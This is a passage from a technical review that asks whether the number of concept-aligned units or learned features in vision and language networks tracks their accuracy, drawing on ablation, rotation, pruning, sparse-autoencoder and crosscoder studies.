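| VGG-13 | 42.2% | 41.9% | 42.7% | 82.8% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 36.4% | 34.3% | 33.8% | 82.0% | 78.2% | 76.7% |

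The researchers report that change is concentrated in the first 100 epochs and that longer training reduces redundancy. In three of the networks, most of the decrease in redundancy came before epoch 119. In ResNet-34, slightly more than half of it came later, though over many more epochs.

The same study also reports values for these four networks after 100 epochs in four other experiments, apparently with the same settings, so the variation between runs gives an estimate of the noise. Redundancy varied by at most 0.8 points, so the decreases of 1.5 to 5.3 points in the table are probably real. Clarity varied by up to 0.7 points in three of the networks but by 3.4 in ResNet-50, whose clarity also dropped to 43.5% at epoch 79 before recovering. The decrease in clarity is therefore convincing for ResNet-34 and for VGG-13 with batch normalisation, uncertain for ResNet-50, and absent in the plain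 VGG-13.

Lower clarity agrees with the falling interpretability score, and the SemanticLens researchers likewise attribute it to more complex concepts. But both measures depend on how much a unit's top images resemble each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers also mention overfitting as a possible cause, because their training set was small. They publish no accuracies next to these values, so it is unclear whether the networks were still improving. They took the first reading at epoch 39, so they would have missed a peak in the first epoch.

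The lower redundancy matters for the choice between total and unique counts, because a layer whose units are less alike can cover more concepts with the same number of units. The unique count could then rise while the average unit becomes harder to understand.

### Removing units from a finished network

Units can still be useful when a measure of them falls while accuracy rises. Ablation tests their usefulness directly, but two well-known experiments seem to have opposite results.

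Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed units one at a time and measured how much the loss on test images increased. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's class selectivity and this increase was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others.

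Morcos and colleagues also removed growing numbers of units in random order. They trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that did best on new images withstood the removal better than the five that did worst. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels were more fragile than networks trained on true ones. The networks that performed better thus depended less on any small group of units, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a network is accurate because of a few excellent detectors.

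Bau and colleagues reached a different result with the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16. For each of the 365 scene classes, they ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced the network's ability to tell that class from all others. They ranked the units on training images and tested the ranking on held-out ones. For ski resorts, the four most important units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

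| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (guessing: 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other classes showed the same pattern as ski resorts. Removing a class's 20 most important units reduced the network's accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, close to chance. Removing the other 492 units reduced it by an average of only 3.6%.

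These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues, mainly because losing one class barely changes overall accuracy. Ski resorts are one of 365 classes of equal size, so failing to recognise any of them would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points. The actual decrease was 0.7 points, which means that the 20 units also helped with other scenes, probably ones with snow or trees. Similarly, removing a unit that is selective for one ImageNet class can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 points, however important the unit is to that class, while removing a unit that serves fifty classes can lower it much more. Gains in other classes may even cancel the loss. Ranadive and colleagues cite a 2018 ablation study by Zhou and others in which removing class-selective units harmed particular classes but improved others, so that overall accuracy stayed the same.

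This explanation is weaker for datasets with only ten classes, such as CIFAR-10, because each class makes up a tenth of the images. For these datasets, the number of units removed probably matters more. If a layer has ten detectors for cars, removing one has little effect because the other nine still respond. Morcos and colleagues compared selective and non-selective units by removing one unit at a time, whereas Bau and colleagues removed up to 20 units that supported the same class. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), also by Leavitt and Morcos, describes a later study that confirmed the finding for single units but found selectivity mildly beneficial when several were removed together.

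The two studies also chose units differently. Morcos and colleagues sorted them by class selectivity and state that they did not examine selectivity for features, which would include concepts such as snow. Bau and colleagues sorted them by how much damage removing them caused, so the top 20 were expected to be important. Their result shows that a few units carry most of the information about a class and that these units often match sensible concepts, but not that a unit matters because it matches a concept. Testing that would require removing equal numbers of units with high and low IoU from the same layer and comparing the losses.

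The closest evidence concerns a much simpler feature, the angle of an edge. In a 2018 study described in *Selectivity considered harmful*, Ukita found that removing units that respond to edges at a particular angle reduced accuracy more than removing units with little preference for any angle. Selectivity for a visual feature may therefore matter for accuracy even if selectivity for a class does not.

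Ablating units in a trained network also can't show whether the network had to learn such units. Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity throughout training and found that networks could do without much of it and sometimes performed better. No comparable experiment has yet reduced the number of concept-aligned units during training without changing anything else. This would be difficult because a penalty on IoU, like the penalty on selectivity, might harm learning in ways unrelated to the units.

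## Networks with equal accuracy and different counts

Zhou and colleagues lowered a finished network's count without changing any of its outputs. They rotated a layer, which mixes its units together, and reversed the mixing in the next step of the network.

### The rotation experiment

They write a network as $g(f(x))$. Here $f$ is everything up to and including the layer of interest, in this case the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on Places205, and $g$ is everything after it. They drew a random rotation $Q$, an orthogonal matrix with 256 rows and columns, and replaced $f(x)$ with $Qf(x)$. Each new unit is then a weighted sum of all the old ones. The transpose of an orthogonal matrix reverses its effect ($Q^TQ = I$), so a modified second half, $g'(r) = g(Q^Tr)$, restores the original result:

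$$g'(Qf(x)) = g(Q^TQf(x)) = g(f(x))$$

Suppose a layer has only two units, a lamp detector and a bed detector, and a lamp gives them activations of 2 and 0. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces these activations with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, so the same lamp now gives 1.41 and −1.41. Before the rotation, a unit in the next layer with weights of 3 and 1 computed 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6. If its weights are changed to 2.83 and −1.41, it still computes 6 from the rotated values. The next layer's output is unchanged, but one of the two rotated units now responds to lamps and beds alike. The mixing is much more thorough with 256 units. The squared weights in each row of $Q$ add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 and no single old unit dominates a new one.

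After the rotation, conv5 had 80% fewer unique detectors. When Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer only partway, the count fell further with larger rotations. They repeated the full rotation ten times on an AlexNet trained on Places365 and on one trained on ImageNet. Both networks lost many detectors. The Places network started with more and lost more.

The experiment was designed to settle whether single units are more meaningful than random combinations of units. Earlier researchers had looked at the images that most activate random combinations and found them as meaningful as the images for single units. If that were generally true, a rotation would change which concepts a layer matches but not how many. Top images can mislead, however. One rotated unit seemed to respond consistently to heads, but its IoU over all of Broden was lower than that of the best unrotated head detector. A fifth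 of the detectors remained after the rotation, which gives some idea of how many concepts Network Dissection finds in directions that training did not favour.

The rotated and unrotated networks give identical scores for every image, so they have the same accuracy on any test, but their counts differ by a factor of five. A network's accuracy, or even its complete outputs, therefore cannot determine how many detectors it has.

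The count and accuracy could still be correlated in networks that people train. Zhou and colleagues constructed the rotated network by hand, and ordinary training may rarely or never produce one like it. One likely reason is that the function that turns negative sums into zero acts on each unit separately, which makes the directions of single units different from all other directions during training. If training nearly always produces aligned units, and networks that learn more form more of them, the count and accuracy would rise together even though rotated networks can exist.

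Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network can learn from a rotated layer. They took an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy on Places365, froze everything up to pool5, and retrained the fully connected layers from new random weights. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the ordinary pool5 activations and to 51.7% with rotated ones. The 0.2-point difference is about what one would expect between two runs of the same network, judging by Khan and colleagues' repeated ResNet-18 runs. The result makes sense because the first fully connected layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, and any weighted sum of the original units is also a weighted sum of the rotated ones.

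This check covers only the last three layers. The frozen layers had formed their detectors in normal training before the rotation. The retraining result therefore doesn't show whether a network could learn equally good early layers without ever forming aligned units.

### Changes to the training recipe

Ordinary training choices can also change the count without a matching change in accuracy. Zhou and colleagues retrained their Places205 AlexNet several times, changing one thing each time.

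| Version of the Places205 AlexNet | Validation accuracy | Detectors in conv5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three repeats with new random weights | about 50.0% | similar numbers, both total and unique |
| Without dropout | 49.2% | more textures, fewer objects |
| With batch normalisation | 50.5% | far fewer |

Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations over a batch of images to a standard mean and spread, which speeds up training. The network that used it was the most accurate of the group and had the fewest detectors. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the three repeats differed so little.

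Zhou and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation makes it easy for a network to rotate its units during training, with much the same effect as their random rotation. They offer this as an intuition, and one reason to doubt it is that batch normalisation rescales units one at a time and doesn't mix them. Another is that ResNets also use batch normalisation, yet have a larger number of unique detectors than any other architecture in the comparison. So either the effect depends on the rest of the network, or greater depth and width outweigh it.

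Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero during training so that the network cannot rely on any small group of them. The baseline AlexNet used it in the fully connected layers. Removing it lowered both accuracy and the number of object detectors but raised the number of texture detectors, so whether the count followed accuracy depends on which categories it includes.

### Wider layers

Widening a layer produced many more detectors at about the same accuracy, the opposite of batch normalisation's effect. Zhou and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, tripled conv5 from 256 to 768 units, and connected the average of each conv5 map directly to the output categories. In a second version, they also tripled the other convolutional layers except conv1. After training on Places365, both versions had accuracy within about half a percentage point of the standard AlexNet's, one below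 it and one above. Conv5 had many more unique detectors in the wider network, and widening all the layers increased the count throughout.

Widening conv5 further, to 1024 and 2048 units, brought no significant increase in unique concepts. If chance matches had produced some of the earlier increase, the count should have kept growing as the layer widened. Zhou and colleagues propose that either AlexNet has a limited ability to separate concepts or only a limited number of concepts help classify scenes. If the second is right, the count would depend partly on the task and level off however wide the layer is.

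The new design differs from the standard AlexNet in width and also lacks the fully connected layers, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of width. Its score for "bedroom" is a weighted sum of the average conv5 activations, with no later layers to combine them in more complicated ways. That could itself encourage units that each respond to something useful, such as beds. A 256-unit version of the same design would show how much of the increase comes from width.

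### Removing weights

Pruning sets individual weights to zero, usually to reduce the memory and computation a network needs. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) studied how pruning affects the count, using ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. In each round of pruning, they removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from an early iteration, and trained the network again. The number of units stays the same, so a pruned layer could still have as many detectors as before.

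The researchers thought pruning might raise the count by removing weights that obscure what a unit responds to, or lower it by forcing several concepts into one unit. They scored 2,048 units in the last group of layers with Network Dissection, using an IoU cut-off of 0.05 instead of the usual 0.04.

Accuracy, the number of detectors and the number of different concepts changed little over the first eight rounds of pruning, and all three matched the original network's with 16.8% of the weights left. With about 10% left, accuracy was one percentage point lower and the count began to decline gradually. Accuracy fell more steeply after that. Three networks trained from different random weights all followed this pattern.

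In this experiment the count tracks accuracy across networks, since both stay level and then fall from about the same point. This is a limited test of the relationship, because both numbers are constant for eight rounds and change only in the last few. Scenes and objects were the concepts most likely to disappear. Frankle and Bau suggest that losing these concepts may contribute to the drop in accuracy, but having too few weights could also cause both.

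The individual detectors were less stable than their total number. After 89% of the weights were removed, nearly 80% of the original detectors still detected a concept, and about 70% of those (roughly 56% of the originals) detected the same concept as before. New detectors replaced most of the rest.

Pruning never raised the count, so the removed weights had not been hiding additional detectors. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports a similar result for a vision transformer: pruning made the weights, but not the computation, more modular. Frankle and Bau point out that removing entire filters, which are the units in Network Dissection, might have a quite different effect.

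Khan and colleagues found more concept-aligned units after pruning a ResNet-18, but they counted them before retraining, when the remaining weights had been reset to their random initial values. The new colour detectors could therefore only have come from setting weights to zero. The number of texture units fell.

Eight rounds of pruning, each removing 40% of the remaining weights, leave 1.7% of the original weights. Over those rounds, the network's accuracy after retraining fell from 94.32% to 91.18%, while the count in the reset network rose. Khan and colleagues believe that pruning removes harmful connections and so stores part of what the network learned in the choice of which weights to keep. They cite a 2019 study by Hattie Zhou and others, which found that pruning tends to remove weights that training would have moved towards zero.

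A simpler explanation is that a unit with very few inputs left can respond only to something simple, such as a colour that an earlier layer passes on. Removing the same number of weights at random would help decide between these explanations. If the count rose just as much, the increase would have little to do with learning.

### Training for more varied concepts

Khan and colleagues also tried to improve a network by changing its units directly. They added the anchor distance, which is low when every concept on a list has a unit near it, to the ordinary classification loss:

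$$L = L_{\mathrm{std}} + \beta\, d_{\mathrm{anchor}}$$

With $\beta$ set to 1, training rewards the units of layer 4 for covering many concepts as well as rewarding correct answers. To do this, the training procedure must be able to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the concept score. IoU doesn't allow this because each pixel is either in the mask or not, so they used CLIP-Dissect with cosine cubed similarity. They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on their subset of Places365 and counted the concept-aligned units on Broden, which they had not used in training.

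| Network | Accuracy | Interpretable units in layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary loss | 47.48 ± 0.13% | 106.3 ± 4.0 |
| ResNet-18, with diversity term | 48.33 ± 0.08% | 147.7 ± 7.0 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary loss | 49.12 ± 0.44% | 544.4 ± 41.0 |
| ResNet-50, with diversity term | 49.32 ± 0.02% | 361 ± 15.7 |

In ResNet-18, the diversity term raised the count by 39% and accuracy by 0.85 points, an accuracy gain several times the spread between runs. In ResNet-50, the same term removed a third of the interpretable units, and accuracy rose by 0.2 points. That increase is less than half the spread between ordinary ResNet-50 runs, so it is safest to treat accuracy as unchanged. Only the ResNet-18 result suggests that more concept-aligned units help a network classify. Khan and colleagues present the diversity term as improving both accuracy and interpretability, but their figures support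 this only for the smaller network.

The reason for the difference is unclear. A ResNet-50 has four times as many units in layer 4 as a ResNet-18. The anchor distance depends only on the unit nearest to each concept, so perhaps more of the ResNet-50's units could drift below the threshold.

Even the ResNet-18 result doesn't show that the additional units caused the gain in accuracy. Any extra loss term can act as a regulariser, which keeps a network from overfitting, or fitting its training images too closely. Khan and colleagues' networks were probably prone to overfitting because their training set was reduced. Training with a diversity term built from shuffled concept vectors would show whether the concepts themselves matter.

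### Transfer accuracy across many networks

The evidence that count and accuracy are linked across networks comes mainly from Zhou and colleagues' comparison of the architectures and training tasks in their study. They used each network's last convolutional layer as a fixed set of features and trained a linear classifier on these features for each of three datasets, indoor67 (scenes), sun397 (scenes) and caltech256 (objects). The classifier's accuracy, called transfer accuracy, measures how useful the layer is for new tasks. It is related to the network's validation accuracy on its own task but is not the same thing.

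Networks with more unique object detectors tended to have higher transfer accuracy on all three datasets. Zhou and colleagues conclude that training tasks that encourage more detectors may also produce more useful features.

However, the networks form two clusters. Some were trained on labelled images from ImageNet or Places. The others are self-supervised, which means they learned from tasks that need no human labels, such as colouring grey photographs or reassembling a cut-up image. The self-supervised networks have few object detectors and much lower transfer accuracy. A difference between two groups can produce a strong correlation even when there is none within either group, as in this invented example.

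| Network (invented) | Training | Object detectors | Transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | self-supervised | 5 | 32% |
| B | self-supervised | 10 | 30% |
| C | self-supervised | 15 | 32% |
| D | labelled images | 40 | 62% |
| E | labelled images | 50 | 60% |
| F | labelled images | 60 | 62% |

The correlation over all six networks is 0.95, but within each group it is exactly zero. In such a case, the count would help only to guess whether a network had trained on labelled images. For the real networks, reporting the correlation separately for each of the two clusters would show how much of it remains.

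All but one of the self-supervised networks use AlexNet or a similar architecture, while the networks trained on labels include much deeper ones, such as ResNet-152. Deeper networks tend to have more units in their last convolutional layer. The extra units could raise the count, and they could also raise transfer accuracy by giving the linear classifier more features. The self-supervised networks also have many texture detectors, so counting those instead of object detectors might rank the networks differently.

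Comparing two networks with the same architecture avoids most of these problems. On caltech256, the best features came from the ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, which has fewer unique object detectors than the ResNet-152 trained on Places365. Zhou and colleagues suggest that accuracy on a new task depends on both how many detectors a network has and how well they suit the task. That seems right, and it limits what we can predict from a count, since a hundred detectors for furniture and buildings may be of little use for telling animals apart.

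### Matching units in image generators

A second piece of evidence comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which make images. In a GAN, one network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into an image, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell these images from real photographs. Training pushes the generator to make images that the discriminator accepts as real. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) adapted Network Dissection to generators. They used a segmentation model to label the objects in each generated image, then checked which units were active where those objects appeared. A unit counted if its IoU with a concept exceeded 0.05 and its pixel accuracy exceeded 75%.

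A generator has no validation accuracy, so the count was compared with a measure of how closely the statistics of generated images resemble those of real ones. The comparison covered three versions of one design, Progressive GAN. The second version gives the discriminator information about how much the images in a batch vary, and the third also normalises the generator's activations at each pixel. Image quality improved at each step. The first change increased the number of different objects, parts and materials that matched a unit by more than 40%, and the second increased the number of matching units by 19%.

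Three related networks are a small sample, and the first change affects the count in a way that has little to do with the units. A discriminator that receives a measure of how much a batch varies will reject a generator whose images are all alike, so the generator has to produce more varied scenes. Bau and colleagues score each generator on its own images, so if one starts to produce fireplaces, its units can match "fireplace" when none could before. The probe images therefore improve along with the network, whereas a classifier can be tested on a fixed set such as Broden. Bau and colleagues write that their method "is not designed to compare the quality of GANs to one another".

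The ablation results are stronger evidence that matching units affect the output. In a network that generates images of conference rooms, turning off the 20 units (out of 512) chosen for people removed most of the people, and the same method removed most of the curtains or windows. Tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser, perhaps because the generator had learned that a conference room must have them. These results show that the units help cause objects to appear in the image, but not that having more such units makes the images better.

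Switching off some of a generator's units can also improve its images. Bau and colleagues looked through the images that most activated each unit and identified 20 units that produced visible flaws. Switching them off lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (lower means more realistic) from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left the distance at 43.17. People preferred the repaired images to the originals in 72.4% of comparisons. The 20 units may or may not have matched a concept, so the effect on the count is unknown.

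### Larger and more accurate vision models

If better networks generally had more understandable units, recent large vision models should be easier to understand than older ones. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* tested this on nine models by having people use example images to predict which of two new images activates a unit more. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million ImageNet images and others on 400 million images from the web. The researchers drew 84 units at random from each model.

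The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but people's success at the task was close to 80% for all of them when the examples were real photographs. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, and none of the models was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the smallest. When the examples were synthetic images made to activate the unit, people did worse with the more accurate models. Models whose errors resembled those of humans were no easier to understand either.

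The researchers deliberately made the task easy by taking the two test images from the extreme ends of each unit's range. For two of the models, they repeated it with less extreme images. Success fell sharply even at the 99th percentile of activation, and units that people understood well in the easy version were often not the ones they understood best in the harder one. Scores of around 80% may therefore make all nine models look more understandable, and more alike, than they are.

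These results concern the average unit, so the number of understandable units could still rise with scale. If people can understand half the units in a layer of 256 and half in a layer of 2,048, the average is the same, but the larger layer has 1,024 understandable units instead of 128. The lack of an effect of scale is evidence against the claim that better networks have a higher share of understandable units. It provides little evidence about their number and no evidence about how many different concepts they cover.

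*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) extends the comparison to foundation models, which had the highest ImageNet accuracy but lagged on interpretability. The paper reports that performance on three tests did not predict whether people could understand a model. For a test of whether models can separate individual objects, it gives a correlation of 0.12 with one of the interpretability scores (p = 0.82). These figures imply a sample of about six models. With so few, only a correlation above roughly 0.8 would be significant by the usual test, so the study could easily miss a moderate link.

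### Language models with matched behaviour

Comparisons between vision models usually leave some difference in performance. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to remove it by training language models to behave alike. From two small language models they made 61 model organisms, which are models given a known behaviour to test whether interpretability methods can find it. Some treated false facts about baking cakes as true, some favoured Italian food, and some brought up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military.

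The researchers instilled each habit with seven training methods. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until models with the same habit showed it about equally often, usually within six percentage points of a reference model. They then applied several interpretability methods, including an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in plain words about another model's activations. They gave the oracle activations from conversations unrelated to the habit and measured how often its answers let an investigator identify the habit.

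Investigators' success at identifying a model's habit varied widely between models that behaved almost identically. The largest differences involved distillation, in which a new model learns from the answers of one that already has the habit. With activation oracles, investigators identified the habit in 41.1% of attempts on average for models trained directly and 16.3% for distilled ones. The rate was 5.6% when the original model had learned its habit from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Szablewski and colleagues also retrained the cake models with the data in a different order. This made little difference, which suggests that the training method matters more than chance, but they could retrain only the cake models, which were already hard to interpret.

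Like the rotation experiment, this result shows that networks can behave alike yet differ in how easily their internals can be interpreted. The match in behaviour is much looser here, since it covers how often one habit appears rather than every output. The researchers also measured whether a method could recover one planted habit, not how many units aligned with concepts. That habit could be hard to recover even if the model's other units were ordinary. They also tried sparse autoencoders, which are separate models that extract learned features from a network's activations, but these gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

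## Counting learned features in language models

Most researchers who track concepts through a language model's training rely on sparse autoencoders. Scoring neurons one at a time, as Network Dissection does for image classifiers, works poorly because many neurons in language models are polysemantic. Paulo and Belrose (2025) use this term in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* for neurons that activate in such varied contexts that no simple explanation fits them.

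### From neurons to learned features

A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose that a layer has two neurons, and that the model represents legal language by the activations (1, 0), French by (0, 1) and numbers by (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron then responds to legal language and to numbers, and the second to French and to numbers. Neither neuron matches a single concept, although each concept has its own direction. (French law would produce (1, 1), which looks like a strong response to numbers, so the arrangement works only if the concepts seldom occur together.)

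A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover such directions. It turns an activation vector $x$ from one layer of the model into a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from that list. The version that Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, used is

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\bigl(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b)\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b$$

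where TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Each position in $z$ is a learned feature, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its direction. With Inaba and colleagues' settings, $x$ has 2,048 numbers, $z$ has 32,768 and $K$ is 32, so the autoencoder rebuilds each activation from 32 of 32,768 possible directions. It uses no concept labels. A person or another language model has to name each feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most.

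Performance also needs a different measure. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct one, measured in nats. A loss of 5 nats means a typical probability of 0.7% for the correct token, and a loss of 2.9 nats means 5.5%. Researchers compare features either with this loss on held-out text or with accuracy on a narrow test, such as choosing the right form of a verb.

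### Six checkpoints of a bilingual model

Inaba and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each of six checkpoints of llm-jp-3-1.8B, a model trained mostly on English and Japanese. The checkpoints run from step 10 to step 988,240, each about ten times as far into training as the one before. At every checkpoint they sorted all 32,768 features by language. A feature counted as English or Japanese if at least 90% of the texts that activated it most were in that language, and as mixed otherwise. They also read the texts for the first 100 features at each checkpoint and sorted these features by how abstract they were.

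Most features were mixed at first. English and Japanese features became more common towards the middle of training, and then the mixed share rose again. The early mixed features responded to apparently random fragments of text, while the late ones responded to the same idea in both languages, such as the definition of a term. The mixed share alone would show the fall and recovery but not this change in the kind of feature.

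Among the features that Inaba and colleagues sorted by hand, those that responded to a single token became more common first, then those that responded to a concept, while the share with no recognisable meaning fell steadily. This is the study's nearest equivalent to a rising detector count. They sorted 100 features per checkpoint, so a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. They did not compare any of these shares with loss or accuracy.

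In *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025), Sawmya, Adler and Shavit also applied sparse autoencoders to successive checkpoints, and to different layers and model sizes. They report that features in several subject areas emerge at clear thresholds in training time and model size.

### Matching features between checkpoints

Shares can't show what became of a particular feature. Feature numbers can't either, because separately trained autoencoders don't list their features in the same order. Swapping two positions along with their weights leaves every reconstruction unchanged. In Inaba and colleagues' study, feature 9 at step 10,000 responds to a Japanese word for equipment, and feature 9 at the last step responds to definitions.

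Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, linked features across checkpoints by comparing what they respond to. They studied two sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with 154 public checkpoints per training run, and trained separate autoencoders at seven of these checkpoints. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, they ran both autoencoders on the same 20,000 tokens and computed the correlation $r(u,v)$ between the activations of every earlier feature $u$ and every later feature $v$. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, and accepted a pair as the same feature if $r$ was at least 0.5. They counted unmatched later features as born and unmatched earlier features as dead.

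They counted births, deaths and long-lived features, defined as those with a matched history covering at least four of the six checkpoints after the start. Pythia-160M had 51 long-lived features and Pythia-410M had 49. Of these, 37 in Pythia-160M and 29 in Pythia-410M existed by step 1,000 of 143,000, when the smaller model's loss was still above 5 nats, compared with about 2.9 at the end. The definition requires long-lived features to appear fairly early, since a feature born after step 40,000 could not be present at four checkpoints, but it doesn't require so many to exist by step 1,000.

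Stecher and colleagues also report that features emerged and died about 40 times as fast in the first 1% of training as afterwards. One interval between their checkpoints covers the first 1,000 steps, and five cover the other 142,000. Even if each interval had produced the same number of births, the rate per step would have been 28 times as high in the first interval as in the rest of training. Much of the reported difference could therefore come from the uneven spacing of the checkpoints.

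A constant number of apparent births is plausible because two autoencoders can learn different features from the same network. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of the finished Pythia-160M. The autoencoders received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose matched features between the two autoencoders, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both methods gave it the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this measure, 42% of the features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%.

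By that standard, someone who trained a new autoencoder for each checkpoint could find 58% turnover in a network that had not changed. Stecher and colleagues' correlation threshold may be easier to meet, but they trained each autoencoder for only 4,000 steps of 64 examples. Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens and found that longer training increased the overlap.

The choice of starting weights could also help explain which features survive. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the features with the most varied activity at step 1,000 lasted to the end, compared with 0.6% of those with the least varied. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active features tended to recur in all nine autoencoders, while the rarest tended not to recur, although there were many exceptions. Broadly active features may simply be easier to find repeatedly.

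Stecher and colleagues have stronger evidence that the long-lived features matter to the model's predictions. They removed all of them at once and measured the increase in loss, then did the same for similar numbers of other features.

| Features removed | Increase in loss, Pythia-160M (nats) | Increase in loss, Pythia-410M (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Equally broad but shorter-lived | 0.57 | 0.14 |
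| Narrow | −0.01 | 0.24 |

In the larger model, long-lived features clearly matter more than shorter-lived ones. The difference is less certain in the smaller model, where the 95% intervals overlap (0.51 to 1.26 for long-lived features and 0.27 to 0.90 for shorter-lived ones).

### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning a single set of features for several checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, passed the same text through every checkpoint $\theta$ and combined the resulting activations $a^\theta(x)$ for each token $x$:

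$$f(x) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_{\theta} W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\theta}\, a^{\theta}(x) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Bigr), \qquad \hat{a}^{\theta}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\theta}\, f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\theta}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero. All checkpoints share the feature activations $f(x)$, so a feature keeps the same index throughout training. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, so the feature's direction and strength can change.

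The training loss includes a penalty that grows with $f_i(x)\,\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\theta}\rVert$, the activation of feature $i$ times the length of its decoder vector at checkpoint $\theta$. The penalty shrinks that vector at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help rebuild the activations, so Ge and colleagues use the vector's length to measure how strongly the feature is present. To check this measure, they trained simple linear classifiers to detect from each checkpoint's activations when a feature was active. The classifiers' error had an average correlation of −0.87 with the vector's length, so features with longer vectors tended to be easier to detect.

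They used 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and of the much larger Pythia-6.9B, 20 of them from before step 10,000. Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the random starting weights, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began forming around step 1,000 and reached full strength at different times afterward. Most of the later-forming features in Pythia-160M were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. A feature that appears at step 1,000 and never disappears would be present at 66%, so most of them evidently lasted for much of the run.

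Ge and colleagues compared when features formed with how the loss changed. Early in training, the model mainly learned how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow one another. The loss fell quickly towards the level that these statistics allow, and most of the new features formed after that, so a count of new features would have missed the steepest improvement in prediction. The AlexNet series similarly began to gain accuracy before it had object detectors.

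More complex features tended to appear later. A language model rated the complexity of 100 features, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when each feature was strongest, which accounts for only about 10% of the variation. The order is clearer for particular types of feature. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which recognise a repeated sequence and help continue it, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

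They also estimated how much each feature contributed to three tasks, including choosing the verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Removing a few dozen of the 98,304 features disrupted performance, and keeping only a few dozen was enough to recover it. The total number of features could therefore change a lot without affecting a given task, as long as those few remained.

### Features that change after accuracy levels off

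Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) chose the checkpoints in *Crosscoding Through Time* by accuracy. They tested Pythia-1B on pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the verb agrees with its subject. Accuracy was near the 50% expected from guessing after 128 million tokens of training and above 90% after 4 billion, or 1.4% of the full training run. It then stayed about the same until training ended at 286 billion tokens.

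They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs and triplets of these checkpoints. For each feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$, they estimated the indirect effect $\mathrm{IE}_i^c$, which is how far removing the feature would move the model from the correct verb towards the wrong one. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^c = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^c|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

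One feature that detects names and titles had a share of 0.08 at 1 billion tokens, 0.15 at 4 billion and 0.77 at 286 billion, so it mattered mainly in the finished model.

The model was equally accurate at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but part of the mechanism behind its answers had been replaced. Many of the 100 most important features were shared between these checkpoints, while many others mattered at only one. Early features often detected a word fragment such as "-ans", and later ones detected grammatical groups such as prepositions or nouns formed from verbs.

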